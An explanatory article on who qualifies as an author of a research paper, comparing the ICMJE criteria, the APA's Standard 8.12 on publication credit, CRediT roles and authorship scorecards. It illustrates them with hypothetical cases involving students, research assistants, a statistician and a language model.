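# Who counts as an author: the APA rules on publication credit, applied to research assistants and AI systems

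## What it means to be an author of a research paper

An author of a research paper is a person named in its byline, the line of names under the title. A novel's author is whoever wrote it, but a research paper's byline may include someone who designed the experiment and wrote little of the text, and may leave out someone who corrected every page. Professional associations, journals and universities have written rules about who belongs in the byline, who should only be thanked, and who is responsible when a paper turns out to be wrong. In psychology, a central rule comes from the American Psychological Association (APA), the professional body for psychologists in the United States.

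A byline gives researchers credit and makes them accountable for the work. Universities rely heavily on publications when they hire, promote and review researchers, so a missing name can hurt a career. Readers can also see from the byline whom to ask about the data, who must correct a mistake, and whom an institution can discipline for fraud. Kiermer, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Creating a responsible authorship culture in science*, call credit and accountability inseparable. They argue that someone who did none of the research cannot answer for it and so deserves no credit, while someone who ought to answer for its reliability has taken on responsibility and so deserves a place on the byline. The group includes editors from PLOS, *JAMA* and *Nature*, who have to deal with papers that go wrong. Universities make the link less often. Of 145 major US research universities with authorship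 guidelines online in September 2024, 61 explicitly connected credit with accountability.

### The four ICMJE criteria

The best-known attempt to turn both purposes into a test comes from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). Its criteria began in medicine, and journals in many other fields now refer to them. Under ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, authorship requires all of the following:

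1. a substantial contribution to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analyzing or interpreting its data;
2. drafting the text, or reviewing it critically for important intellectual content;
3. final approval of the version that the journal will publish;
4. agreement to be accountable for all aspects of the work, in the sense of ensuring that someone properly investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity.

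When ICMJE (2026) announced that year's revision of its recommendations, the list of changes did not include these criteria.

An author must meet all four criteria. A technician who collected all the data but never saw a draft meets only the contribution criterion. A colleague who rewrote the discussion section but had no part in the study itself does not meet the contribution criterion. Neither is an author, and both belong in the acknowledgments. Anyone who meets all four criteria is entitled to be on the byline, even if the rest of the team would prefer otherwise.

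A senior researcher could abuse the approval requirement by never sending a junior researcher the draft, then leaving them off the paper because they hadn't approved it. The ICMJE rules this out by saying that everyone who contributed substantially to the research should get the chance to review, help draft and approve the manuscript. A person who has made such a contribution should therefore miss out on authorship only if they decline to meet the other criteria or are unable to.

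Under the accountability criterion, a psychologist whose coauthor analyzed brain scans should know which coauthor is responsible for that analysis, have confidence in that coauthor's integrity, and make sure any doubts about the work are properly answered. The psychologist does not have to defend the analysis unaided. One person, the corresponding author, handles communication with the journal and should stay reachable after publication, but the other authors remain accountable too.

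Kiermer and colleagues find such criteria too rigid for large teams. Someone at one site of an international project may have gathered data or written the analysis code without drafting or critically reading the paper, and may lack the expertise to judge most of it. Kiermer and colleagues propose that each author take responsibility for their own part, and that at least one author take responsibility for the whole.

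### When contribution is the only test

The American Physical Society's guidelines for physicists, in *Publication Practices*, have a shorter rule. Authorship goes to people who made a significant contribution to the "concept, design, execution or interpretation" of a study, and all of them should be offered it. The rule does not separately require them to draft or approve anything. Each author must correct or retract errors promptly, but this duty comes with authorship, whereas ICMJE makes accepting accountability a condition of becoming an author.

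The APS wording and the ICMJE criteria usually lead to the same result, since a person who did a large part of the research can usually also read the draft and agree to take responsibility for it. But suppose a researcher designs an experiment and dies before anyone writes it up. She is an author under the APS wording but not under a literal reading of the ICMJE criteria, because she approved nothing and can't answer questions about the work. Software that produces a central result raises a similar difficulty. If only the size of the contribution matters, almost the only reason to exclude the software is the assumption that contributors are people. ICMJE therefore bases its ban on chatbot authors on responsibility rather than on how much they contributed.

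McNutt, Bradford and colleagues (2018) take a position in between in *Transparency in authors' contributions and responsibilities to promote integrity in scientific publication*, which adapts the ICMJE text for science at large. The ICMJE requires an author to contribute to both the research and the writing, but under their version either is enough. A person can qualify by making a substantial contribution to the design, data or software, or by drafting or substantively revising the paper. Approval and accountability remain compulsory. On these terms, a technician who did none of the writing could be an author, and so could a colleague who only rewrote the discussion.

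In *Authorship*, the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals and publishers, says that every definition of authorship requires at least a substantial contribution and accountability for the work and its published form. That is a slight overstatement unless the physicists' duty to correct errors counts as accountability. Standard 8.12 of the APA's ethics code also ties both credit and responsibility to contribution. None of these texts quantifies "substantial," so teams still have to argue about which contributions qualify.

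### Acknowledgments, contributor statements and CRediT

Help that falls short of authorship earns a note of thanks in the paper's acknowledgments. Under the ICMJE rules, raising money, general supervision of a research group, administrative support, and help with writing, editing or proofreading do not by themselves make someone an author. The acknowledgments should specify what each person did. Readers may assume that the people thanked endorse the findings, so ICMJE advises editors to require written permission from each of them.

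A byline gives little idea of who did what. Even the order of names can mislead, because economists often list authors alphabetically while biologists use the order to signal how much each person contributed. Many journals therefore ask for a contributor statement, a short account of each author's part. The standard vocabulary for these statements is the Contributor Role Taxonomy, or CRediT, which became an American national standard in 2022, according to NISO's *Contributor Role Taxonomy (CRediT)*. (NISO is the US standards body for publishing and libraries.) It has 14 roles:

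- **Planning and running the project:** conceptualization, methodology, supervision, project administration, funding acquisition, and resources (supplying materials, patients or computing).
- **Doing the research:** investigation (performing experiments or collecting evidence), data curation, formal analysis, software, and validation (checking that results can be reproduced).
- **Presenting it:** visualization, writing the original draft, and reviewing and editing.

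The grouping is only for convenience; the standard lists the roles without grouping them. NISO's *CRediT role descriptors* states that the taxonomy is "not designed to determine authorship," and two of its roles, funding acquisition and supervision, closely match activities that ICMJE considers insufficient for authorship by themselves. The labels are also broad. "Formal analysis" applies both to a person who invented a statistical method for the study and to one who ran a routine test.

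In 1997 the medical editor Drummond Rennie and two colleagues went further and proposed replacing authorship with "contributorship," a full public account of what each person did. Kiermer and colleagues object that the committees that assess researchers have no reliable way to count contributors. People who moved from a byline to a list of contributors would lose the credit the reform was supposed to secure for them.

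### Ghost authors and gift authors

A ghost author did enough to be an author but does not appear on the byline. McNutt and colleagues say the usual motive is to hide a conflict of interest. *Authorship attribution*, guidance from the Technical University of Denmark, gives the example of a drug company employee who expects a paper to be better received under the name of someone at a public university who took no part in the research. The person named is a gift author, also called a guest or honorary author, who contributed nothing of substance and is often on the byline because of rank. Gift authors take credit for research they cannot explain. Because the ghost author is not named, readers do not know who could explain the research or whose interests to allow for.

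In *The Ethics of Scholarship*, a discussion of the APA code for psychotherapists, Barnett (2017) uses "ghost" more broadly, for anyone who deserves authorship but does not get it. McNutt and colleagues use a separate term, "orphan author," for a person whom the drafting team unfairly omits. The separate term is useful because a research assistant whom a professor leaves off a paper is not hiding anything. Such omissions can come from habit as well as malice. In *A responsible authorship culture is needed and it is a collective responsibility*, Kiermer, Bibbins-Domingo and Skipper (2026) blame a tradition of rewarding only "intellectual contributions," which often keeps the people who look after data, code and methods off the author list.

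It is hard to say how often bylines are wrong. Barnett cites a 2005 survey in which 10 percent of researchers admitted to assigning authorship credit inappropriately. The figure is old, and because it relies on self-reports, the true rate at the time was probably higher.

### Which rules bind whom

According to guidance from the University of Alaska Fairbanks, nearly everything about authorship rests on guidelines and "unspoken custom," apart from copyright law and the federal definitions of research misconduct. A rule's force depends on who has adopted it.

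The APA code binds the association's members and student affiliates. Under APA's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017), the association can punish violations, up to ending a person's membership, and can notify other bodies. State licensing boards also apply the code to psychologists who never joined. The California Business and Professions Code makes it the state board's standard in disciplinary cases. The Oregon Board of Psychology's *Code of Professional Conduct* applies it to all licensees, residents and applicants. The Arizona Board of Psychologist Examiners' *Rules of Professional Conduct* adopt the 2003 version of the standards and exclude later amendments. This has not affected publication credit so far, because the 2010 and 2016 amendments did not change Standard 8.12. That may soon change, because the APA is revising the whole code. APA's *Ethics Committee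 Presents*, a program for its August 2026 convention, included a session on the current draft. If the wording on credit changes, psychologists in Arizona would stay under the old text until their board acted.

None of this applies to a research psychologist with no license and no APA membership, who answers instead to journals and an employer. Journals decide what they publish, and the Council of Science Editors' *Authorship and Authorship Responsibilities* says their editors have the right to define authorship. The ICMJE criteria are recommendations that apply only where a journal or university adopts them. *Integration of Credit and Accountability Principles in Authorship Policies of Science Journals*, by Hosseini, Adams and colleagues, reviewed the policies of 13 journals, publishers and other bodies and found that 5 had adopted the ICMJE guidelines, while 7 recommended CRediT. Cambridge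 University Press's *Authorship and contributorship for journals* leaves who counts as an author to each discipline's norms, but expects all listed authors to be accountable.

ICMJE tells editors not to arbitrate authorship disputes between coauthors, but to refer them to the institution where the work was done. Brown University follows the ICMJE criteria but lets disciplines differ over what makes a contribution substantive. Talking early would prevent some of these disputes, yet only 59 of the 145 universities in a survey by Kiermer and colleagues told prospective authors to meet and discuss their expectations.

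### Four questions about any byline

Since the rules differ, it helps to ask the same four questions about every case: who contributed substantially, who approved the text, who can answer for errors, and who received credit. The answers to the first three are facts about the people and tools involved. Problems start when the credit given in the paper does not match those facts.

For a hypothetical paper on whether an afternoon nap helps people remember new vocabulary, a doctoral student designs the experiment, tests 80 volunteers and writes the first draft. A professor, who won the grant and runs the laboratory, approves the final draft without comment. A statistician, whom the laboratory pays by the hour, works out how the analysis should treat volunteers who dropped out. The main result depends on this choice, but the statistician never hears about the paper again. A language model writes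 the code for the graphs, polishes the introduction and suggests an explanation of the result, which the student keeps. The byline lists the professor and the student, and the paper mentions nobody else.

| | Contributed substantially? | Approved the text? | Can answer for errors? | Received credit? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Student | Yes: design, data, draft | Yes | Yes, except on the dropouts | Author |
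| Professor | No: funding and general supervision | Yes | Only by asking others | Author |
| Statistician | Yes: analysis | No, never saw it | Yes, on the analysis | None |
| Language model | Arguably: an interpretation, graph code | No | No | None |

The professor is a gift author by the ICMJE criteria. The statistician is an orphan author in McNutt and colleagues' sense, and being paid hourly does not change that, because the criteria do not mention pay. The professor cannot object that the statistician never approved the draft, because nobody sent it to the statistician. This causes practical harm when a reader writes to ask about the dropouts and neither named author can explain what happened to them.

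The student sends the statistician the manuscript. If she reviews it critically, approves it and accepts accountability, she becomes an author. If she would rather not, the student thanks her in the acknowledgments, with her permission. The professor either moves to the acknowledgments or does substantial work on interpreting the data before the paper is submitted. If a research assistant had proposed the language model's explanation of the result, it might have counted as a substantial contribution. But a model cannot take responsibility for an explanation, so under ICMJE's rules the human authors have to disclose that they used one and take responsibility for whatever they kept from it.

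## The APA rule on publication credit, clause by clause

If the professor in the nap study is a psychologist bound by the APA's ethics code, the byline must also satisfy Standard 8.12, "Publication Credit." Clause (a) limits what psychologists may take credit for, clause (b) covers the order of names and minor help, and clause (c) protects doctoral students who publish their dissertations.

### Claiming credit and sharing it out

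Under clause (a) of the APA standard, psychologists may claim credit, and must take responsibility, only for work they "actually performed" or "substantially contributed" to. The professor, who won the grant and approved the draft, has no good claim to authorship under this clause. But the clause only stops people from claiming too much, so it doesn't help the statistician, who neither claimed nor received credit.

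Clause (b) requires principal authorship (being named first) and all other publication credits to "accurately reflect the relative scientific or professional contributions of the individuals involved," whatever their status. A professor may not be listed ahead of a student merely for being a professor, and a department chair may not be listed as an author merely for holding that position. Because credit depends on relative contributions, a student who ran half the analyses might be listed second of two authors on one paper and fifth of six on another.

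People who made minor contributions are thanked in a footnote or an introductory statement. Without this provision, clause (a) would be very broad, since "actually performed" sets no minimum size. An assistant who typed in 80 questionnaires performed that work, and the researchers owe her some credit. Whether she belongs in the byline or in a footnote depends on whether her help was minor, and the code does not define "minor."

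Under clause (c), a student is the principal author of any multi-author article based substantially on the student's doctoral dissertation, "except under exceptional circumstances." Faculty advisers must also discuss credit with students as early as feasible, and again as the work goes on. Clauses (a) and (b) determine whether the adviser should be an author at all, as they would for anyone else.

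Standard 8.11, on plagiarism, matters most to people whose help was too small to earn authorship. Psychologists may not present "portions of another's work or data as their own," even if they cite the source occasionally. If an assistant drafts two paragraphs of an introduction and the professor publishes them without mentioning her, she can complain of plagiarism even if she has no claim to authorship. The *Publication Manual of the American Psychological Association* (2020), APA's guide to writing and publishing research, defines plagiarism as presenting another person's words, ideas or images as one's own, even unintentionally. Standard 8.11 mentions only work and data, so the manual's inclusion of ideas helps a student who suggested a hypothesis in a meeting and later finds it in someone else's article.

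### How the wording changed

In a 1951 text, two years before the earliest ethics code on its own list, the APA called the assignment of authorship the most common ethical dilemma in publishing. Oberlander and Spencer (2006), in *Graduate Students and the Culture of Authorship*, report that the text contained several vignettes and described many ways in which students and faculty might work together. Later editions replaced most of that detail with general principles.

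In 1983 the APA's Ethics Committee issued a policy statement on articles based on dissertations. As Fine and Kurdek (1993) summarize it in *Reflections on Determining Authorship Credit and Authorship Order on Faculty-Student Collaborations*, the statement reserved first authorship for the student, because a dissertation is by definition the student's own original work. Supervisors could be listed only as second author, and only if they had made "substantial contributions." The statement also suggested that student and supervisor agree on authorship before anyone wrote the article. Fine and Kurdek point out that the committee never defined "substantial contributions" and gave no guidance for students who worked on a professor's project that wasn't part of a dissertation.

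Supervisors could still read the statement generously. University of Waterloo's *Publishing graduate research*, which adapts it for leisure studies, says second authorship is expected when the supervisor makes a major intellectual contribution. Supervisors who provide only encouragement, critiques or editing should not normally expect it. For contributions in between, such as supplying the database or financial support, second authorship is a "courtesy." Courtesy authorship in return for money is hard to reconcile with the present clause (b), which requires credit to reflect scientific or professional contributions. Costa and Gatz (1992), in *Determination of Authorship Credit in Published Dissertations*, asked faculty and graduate students to assign credit in hypothetical cases and found that second authorship for dissertation advisers was "largely automatic."

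The *Ethics Code* of 1992 replaced the 1983 statement. Its section 6.23 had clause (b) in almost exactly today's words. The section extended the protection for students to cover a "dissertation or thesis," but weakened it by making the student only "usually" the principal author. The APA adopted the present wording in 2002, and it took effect in 2003.

| | 1992 code | 2002 code |
| --- | --- | --- |
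| Credit for work that psychologists did not perform themselves | If they "contributed" to it | If they "substantially contributed" to it |
| Student work covered | "Dissertation or thesis" | "Doctoral dissertation" |
| Student as principal author | "Usually" | "Except under exceptional circumstances" |
| Discussing credit with students | No duty in this section | As early as feasible, and later as appropriate |
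| Plagiarism | "Substantial portions or elements" of another's work | "Portions" of another's work |

Oberlander and Spencer, drawing on the psychologist Celia Fisher, explain two of the changes. The word "substantially" was meant to make clear that authorship requires an intellectual contribution, and to remind authors that they are responsible for what they publish. A reader who has only the code could reasonably think the word refers to the amount of work. The APA removed "thesis" because master's and undergraduate theses often need a great deal of help from faculty. A master's student who did most of the research can still be first author, but now has to show that contribution under clause (b).

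In the same revision that added "substantially" to the rule on credit, the APA removed "substantial" from the rule on plagiarism. As a result, psychologists must contribute more to someone else's work before they may claim a share of the credit, and they can break the plagiarism rule by copying a smaller part of it.

APA Science Student Council's *A Graduate Student's Guide to Determining Authorship Credit and Authorship Order* (2006) presents a passage as Section 8.12 of the 2002 code, but the passage still has the old wording, "usually" and "dissertation or thesis." A master's student who relied on the guide would have expected a protection that the APA had withdrawn.

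### Which tasks are substantial

The code does not define "substantially," and this seems deliberate. In the introduction, the APA explains that it uses modifiers such as "reasonably" and "appropriate" partly to allow for professional judgment and partly to avoid rigid rules that would soon be out of date. It defines "reasonable" as the prevailing judgment of psychologists doing similar work in similar circumstances. In practice, psychologists settle the meaning of "substantially" in much the same way, by asking what others in the field would accept.

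APA's manual gives them something more specific to go on. Authorship is for people who make a substantial contribution and accept responsibility for the published work. It includes those who do the writing, and also those who make substantial scientific contributions, which may consist of:

- formulating the problem or hypothesis;
- structuring the experimental design;
- organizing and conducting the analysis;
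- interpreting the results.

Several other tasks normally earn only an acknowledgment. They include building the apparatus, advising about the analysis, collecting or entering data, modifying a computer program, recruiting participants and obtaining animals. Making routine observations or diagnoses does not qualify someone as an author either. Much of what research assistants do is on this list.

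The manual adds that combinations of these and other tasks "may justify authorship." An assistant who recruited and tested the participants, entered the data and adapted the software could argue that these four lesser tasks are together enough. The manual gives no rule for deciding when a combination is enough. It advises collaborators to decide as early as practicable which tasks or combinations will earn authorship, and to reconsider if people end up doing more or less than expected.

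Some contributions could fit either list. The nap study's statistician worked out a method for handling the volunteers who dropped out. The professor could call that "advising about the analysis," a lesser task, while the statistician could call it organizing the analysis. The statistician has the better argument because the main result depended on the method.

Fine and Kurdek tried to state a principle behind such lists. To earn authorship, a student's contribution as a whole should be creative and intellectual, integral to completing the paper, and of a kind that requires an overview of the project. Entering data, typing, and running analyses that a supervisor has specified do not qualify, however many hours they take. Fine and Kurdek are stricter than the manual in that they think even one or two professional tasks may not be enough for authorship. Their principle explains why data entry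 ranks so low. It also makes it harder to see how routine tasks could add up to authorship, unless someone who does nearly all of them comes to understand the project as a whole.

### The scorecard

In 1985 Roger Winston proposed replacing some of this judgment with arithmetic. A worksheet based on Winston's article, APA's *Activities Associated with Research Manuscript/Poster* (2023), gives each task a fixed number of points:

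| Task | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Conceiving and refining the research idea | 50 |
| Writing the first draft | 50 |
| Constructing an instrument or questionnaire | 40 |
| Collecting and preparing data, including coding and entry | 40 |
| Designing the research | 30 |
| Writing the second draft | 30 |
| Searching the literature | 20 |
| Selecting an instrument | 10 |
| Choosing statistical tests | 10 |
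| Performing the statistical analysis | 10 |
| Interpreting the statistical analysis | 10 |
| Editing the manuscript | 10 |
| Redrafting a page in later drafts | 2 |

The collaborators divide the points for each task among themselves. They go by the share of time spent or pages written for tasks such as drafting, by quality for tasks such as research design, and by both quantity and quality for data collection. Anyone whose points total at least 50 is an author, and in Winston's scheme the authors are listed in order of their scores.

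Suppose an assistant on a study of exam stress interviews 60 students, codes all the recordings and enters the codes in a spreadsheet. She does this work alone, so she receives all 40 points for data collection. That is 10 short of the minimum for authorship, so she is named in the acknowledgments.

Suppose the assistant also designs the study. She decides to interview each student twice, once in an ordinary week and once during exams, and decides how to choose the students. The 30 points for research design bring her total to 70, and she becomes an author. If the professor did half of the design work, the assistant would get 15 points for design and still qualify with 55, because she needs only a third of the design points to reach 50. Her place in the byline would depend on the others' points. If the professor had the idea and wrote the first draft, for 100 points, the professor would come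 first.

So far the scores match what most psychologists would probably say, but small changes to the example cause problems. If the assistant has no part in the design but runs the statistical tests that the professor chose, she gains 10 points, reaches 50 and becomes an author. Fine and Kurdek would count neither data entry nor prespecified analysis as professional work. A researcher who only designs the whole study gets 30 points and does not become an author, although the manual lists design among the substantial contributions. Interpreting the statistical analysis, which is also close to one of the manual's substantial contributions, earns only as many points as editing.

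Other psychologists have chosen very different weights. Belwalkar and Toaddy (2014), in *Authorship Determination Scorecard*, adapted the worksheet with students and faculty at Louisiana Tech University. Their version has no row for collecting data. Research design is worth 80 points instead of 30, and anyone who earns any points at all is an author. The two scorecards give these results:

| What the assistant does | APA worksheet | Belwalkar and Toaddy |
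| --- | --- | --- |
| Collects and codes all the data | 40: acknowledgment | 0: not an author |
| Collects and codes the data, and designs the study | 70: author | 80: author |
| Collects and codes the data, and runs the tests the professor chose | 50: author | 40: author |
| Only designs the study | 30: acknowledgment | 80: author |
| Only does a quarter of the literature search | 5: acknowledgment | 5: author |

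At Louisiana Tech, an assistant who summarizes a few articles counts as an author, but one who spends a year interviewing people does not. Neither scorecard comes with evidence that its weights are right, and it is hard to imagine what that evidence would be.

The cutoff is also arbitrary. Leaving aside redrafted pages, the APA worksheet has 310 points, so at most six people can reach 50. A project with a dozen serious contributors would have to lower the minimum to credit them all. The worksheet allows this. Its scores are estimates that the team can renegotiate, and the final order of names need not follow them. The student council's guide suggests giving less weight to the idea when a study mainly replicates an earlier one, and removing the statistical tasks from some qualitative projects. These adjustments are sensible, but they require the judgment that the points were supposed to replace.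 People of unequal power also have to negotiate them, as Oberlander and Spencer warn, and a student may not feel able to tell a professor that interviewing deserves 60 points.

Fine and Kurdek object that a fixed scale ignores differences in ability. They would expect less of an undergraduate than of an experienced researcher for the same level of credit, and would weight the points accordingly. According to Oberlander and Spencer, Winston accepted weighting by competence. They also note that few researchers had taken up scoring procedures after nearly 20 years.

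The worksheet is still useful for starting a conversation, mainly because the points in each row must add up to a fixed total. As director of the APA's Ethics Office, Stephen Behnke said in the APA article *Research ethics* that people "often overvalue their contributions to a project," and that both sides in a dispute may sincerely believe they are right. If a student and a professor each claim 40 of the 50 points for the research idea, they learn that they remember the project differently. It is better to find this out before they write the paper than after a journal has accepted it.

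### Who passes one test and fails the other

The ICMJE criteria and the APA rules usually identify the same authors, but research assistants can qualify more easily under the ICMJE criteria, where acquiring data can be a substantial contribution. An assistant who gathered a large dataset, critically revised the manuscript, approved it and accepted accountability could meet all four criteria. *Authorship Guidelines for Graduate Programs*, a college rule on the same pattern, also puts acquiring data alongside designing the study. Under APA's manual, collecting data is a lesser task, and the assistant would have to argue that it counts in combination with the revisions. Not all psychologists follow the manual on this point. Stony Brook University's *Authorship Guidelines*, written for its psychology department, quote Standard 8.12 in full and then list collecting and preparing data as contributions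 that may warrant authorship.

A researcher who designs an experiment, reads the final draft and accepts responsibility for it, but contributes nothing to the text, is an author under the APA rules. She does not meet the ICMJE requirement to draft the paper or review it critically, though she could easily do so by commenting carefully on the draft. Someone who only wrote the article also counts as an author under the APA manual, but not under the ICMJE rules, which require a substantial contribution to the research itself.

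Standard 8.12 and the manual can also lead to different results. Suppose the researcher who designed the experiment leaves science and stops answering email. Under Standard 8.12, she still deserves credit for her contribution. But the manual requires everyone in the byline of an accepted paper to confirm in writing that they agree to be an author, approve the order of names and accept the responsibilities of authorship, and she has not done so. On this point the manual is close to the ICMJE criteria, while Standard 8.12 is closer to the physicists' rule, which bases authorship on contribution alone.

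The APA code paired responsibility with credit in 1992, but the ICMJE criteria of 2004, as Oberlander and Spencer list them, still required only contribution, drafting or revising, and final approval. The present ICMJE requirement is broader than the APA's. Authors must agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work, whereas clause (a), read literally, has psychologists take responsibility only for work they performed or substantially contributed to. A psychologist whose coauthor faked the brain scans could cite that wording to deny responsibility, but the ICMJE would still expect the psychologist to help make sure that someone investigated.

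The four ICMJE criteria determine only who is an author. Clause (b) of the APA standard also covers the order of names, which psychologists often argue about.

### How psychologists enforce the standard

A student who believes that an adviser has broken Standard 8.12 would normally begin by talking to the adviser. Under the code, psychologists should try to resolve a violation informally when that seems appropriate. If the violation has caused substantial harm or the informal approach fails, they should take further action, such as reporting it to an ethics committee, a state licensing board or the institution where the work took place.

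In 2018 the APA announced that it would accept complaints against members only when no other forum could hear them. Its complaints page refers people to the licensing board if the psychologist has a license, and advises students with a complaint about a faculty member to look into their school's grievance procedures. If another body acts against a member, the APA can then review the matter. The APA explains that, unlike a government agency, it has no powers of investigation, and that it cannot revoke a license, award money or make a psychologist do what the complainant asks. So even if it expelled an adviser over a complaint, it could not make the adviser add a missing name to a paper.

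Pope (2018), in *The American Psychological Association Outsources Adjudication of Ethics Complaints*, objects that the association now adopts ethical standards without taking responsibility for enforcing them among its members. Other bodies apply their own rules, and many state boards had not adopted the current APA code. This is a serious problem for authorship because a student whose adviser has no license will probably have to complain to the university, which may follow the ICMJE criteria, a local policy or no written rule at all. Clause (c) then helps the student only if the university chooses to consider it.

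The code gives complainants some protection by barring psychologists from denying anyone a job, admission to a program, tenure or promotion solely because that person made an ethics complaint. Because of the word "solely", an adviser could still find another reason, and the rule does not bind colleagues from other disciplines. A breach of the code also does not by itself make a psychologist liable in court.

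Complaints fall under the version of the code in force when the conduct took place, so the present Standard 8.12 would still apply to a byline published before a new code takes effect. A December 2024 draft of the new code (APA, 2024) would keep the standards enforceable by the APA's Ethics Committee and by any other body that adopts them.

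## Students and research assistants: when help earns authorship

Few disputes over a student's place in a byline are likely to reach a licensing board, because students depend on the people they would have to complain about. The student and the supervisor usually settle the matter themselves, under a standard that doesn't define "substantially" and gives special protection only to doctoral dissertations. Fine and Kurdek wrote four hypothetical cases to show how difficult this can be, and gave a verdict on each. They based their verdicts on the 1992 code, and the current Standard 8.12 doesn't always support them.

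### Four student–faculty cases

A doctoral student in clinical psychology did his dissertation research at a practicum site, where trainees work under supervision. He and the practicum supervisor developed the idea. The chair of his dissertation committee later suggested an article, and the student agreed to write it. Early drafts listed the student first, the practicum supervisor second and the chair third. After many drafts the student lost interest, and the chair extensively reanalyzed the data and finished the paper.

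Fine and Kurdek have no doubt that the student is an author, since he helped with the idea and the design, collected the data and wrote several drafts. They think his place as first author depends on whether all three had understood that he would keep it even if he stopped doing his share. His claim is stronger under Standard 8.12, which keeps him first unless the circumstances are exceptional, because the article is based on his doctoral dissertation. Losing interest after many drafts hardly seems exceptional. The chair's best argument is that if the reanalysis replaced most of the dissertation's findings, the article might no longer be "substantially based" on it. Oberlander and Spencer, writing as graduate students, would let a supervisor take first place only if the manuscript needed extensive rewriting or further analysis, and only after giving the student a last chance to publish.

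In another case, an undergraduate proposed the topic of her honors thesis, collected and entered the data, and wrote the thesis under very close supervision. Her supervisor developed most of the method, ran the statistics, and then wrote an article about the whole project. The thesis contained about a third of the article's material. Fine and Kurdek would make the student second author. But if she had the interest and skill to expand the thesis herself, they think her supervisor would be ethically obliged to help her, and she would be first author.

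Clause (c) does not cover honors theses, so under Standard 8.12 only relative contributions matter. The faculty member contributed more, so the student is second author here too. The standard only requires credit to match what people did, whereas Fine and Kurdek would also require a supervisor to offer a student the chance to do more.

They also describe a more independent honors student, who chose her topic, looked for existing measures, found none suitable and developed a new one with her supervisor. She collected the data and wrote a thesis that needed few revisions. The supervisor ran the statistics, wrote the article because the student lacked the skills, and listed her as first author. Reviewers then asked for a major revision that brought in parts of the study outside the thesis. Fine and Kurdek say the supervisor should have contacted the student when the reviews arrived. If she had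 taken part in the revision, she would still have deserved first authorship.

This is a closer call under clause (b). The supervisor did the analysis and wrote the article, while the student supplied the topic, half of the measure and all of the data. One of Fine and Kurdek's reasons is that she needed surprisingly little supervision for someone so inexperienced. That is admirable, but it doesn't increase her contribution to the article.

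The same difficulty is greater with a master's student who joined a study that a psychologist and a psychiatrist had already designed. They gave him several articles to start with. He found more literature, collected and analyzed some of the data, and wrote his thesis under the psychologist's supervision. The two professionals then did further analyses and wrote an article on parts of the study without asking him to contribute. Fine and Kurdek would still make him third author. They consider his contributions, taken together, to be professional, and add that he "functioned up to his relatively low level of scholarly competence."

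Fine and Kurdek call this a "relative standard," but clause (b) uses "relative" differently, to compare each person's contribution with the other contributions to the paper. Fine and Kurdek also allow for ability, as they would when weighting points on a scorecard. Without this allowance, the master's student has a claim only if the article used his analyses or his text. If it used only the data he collected, the authors would normally thank him in a note under the APA's manual. Third authorship would also make him partly responsible for an article that nobody had asked him to work on, so the two professionals should at least send him the draft.

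### What faculty and students award each other

Costa and Gatz had already tested how other academics decide such cases. For *Determination of Authorship Credit in Published Dissertations*, they asked faculty and graduate students to assign credit in six short scenarios. The scenarios combined three levels of adviser input into the research with two purposes, a dissertation or a project outside any degree, so Costa and Gatz could see how much each factor affected the credit.

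Advisers who contributed more received more credit, as they should. Faculty gave students more credit for dissertations than for other research, which fits the APA's view of a dissertation as the student's own work. But they gave dissertation advisers second authorship almost regardless of input, which was more credit than the guidelines of the time recommended. Clause (b) rules out giving someone that place for being the adviser.

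Students gave advisers more credit than advisers gave themselves, which Costa and Gatz had not expected. Senior faculty were also more generous to students than junior faculty, but Costa and Gatz found this only in an analysis they ran afterwards, so it is weaker evidence than the results of their planned tests. Fine and Kurdek suggest that students seek out senior professors more often for advice on research, or that senior professors can be more generous because they feel less pressure to publish.

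Oberlander and Spencer object that short scenarios leave out the amount of work. "Student A collects the data" could describe an afternoon's work or three years' work. Still, repeated surveys can show whether attitudes are changing. In a survey reported in *Psychology of the scientist* (2000), 203 psychology faculty and graduate students considered writing, developing ideas and designing the research important for authorship. According to Oberlander and Spencer, faculty in that survey were more willing to give students authorship than faculty had been 30 years earlier.

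A more recent experiment included a student assistant who only helped to collect data. Pruschak and Hopp (2022), in *And the credit goes to …*, surveyed 2,222 social scientists in 2018. When a professor and a postdoctoral researcher contributed about equally, 29 percent of respondents made the assistant an author too. When one researcher did most of the work and a colleague did the minimum that ICMJE requires, only 9 percent did. The ICMJE criteria exclude the assistant in both scenarios because the assistant had no part in writing or revising the paper. Many respondents evidently had no settled view on whether helping with data collection earns authorship.

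The lead researcher's rank also affected their answers. The colleague who did the minimum was always a professor, but Pruschak and Hopp randomly varied whether the lead was a postdoc or another professor. For the same work, 71 percent of respondents made the colleague an author when the lead was a professor, compared with 62 percent when the lead was a postdoc. Fewer than 5 percent of the people who received the invitation took part, so the percentages may not describe social scientists in general. The difference is still good evidence that rank influenced the respondents, because the lead's rank was assigned at random.

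### How often people think the credit was wrong

In a 2005 survey of APA members, 165 of 604 respondents (27 percent) felt they had been involved in an unfair or unethical assignment of authorship. Women and untenured faculty were more likely to say so. Oberlander and Spencer report nearly a third because they include people who said they "may have been" involved.

The 27 percent is the share of respondents who answered yes, not the share of psychology papers with unfair bylines. A respondent with 40 papers could answer yes because of one of them. Each answer also gives only one side of a dispute. An assistant who thinks that entering data deserves authorship will report an injustice that isn't one under Standard 8.12, while a professor who received a gift authorship may see nothing wrong.

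Nonresponse can distort the result even more. If the 604 respondents were a fifth of the members invited, the true rate would be about 5 percent if no nonrespondent had ever been involved in an unfair assignment, and about 85 percent if all of them had. Neither extreme is plausible, but people with a grievance have more reason to fill in a questionnaire about authorship.

The survey is especially weak evidence about students, since only four respondents were graduate students. Welfare and Sackett (2010), in *Authorship in Student-Faculty Collaborative Research*, analyzed responses from 1,346 students and faculty in education and some social sciences at 36 US research universities, and found practices and perceptions that did not match ethical guidelines. By contrast, Geelhoed, Phillips and colleagues (2007), in *Authorship decision making*, found that most of the 109 randomly selected authors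 they surveyed were satisfied with how their teams had decided on credit and reported few disagreements, but a sample of authors excludes people who were never credited as one.

The closest recent update for psychology is a survey by researchers in Belgium, covered in Retraction Watch's *Gift authorship common in psychology, survey suggests* (2024). Almost half of more than 800 respondents had seen gift authorship more than once in studies they were involved in. Fewer than one in five had seen someone who deserved authorship left out. About 30 percent of the people invited responded, and they were not a random sample. The questions differ from those of 2005, so comparing the two surveys can't show whether matters have improved.

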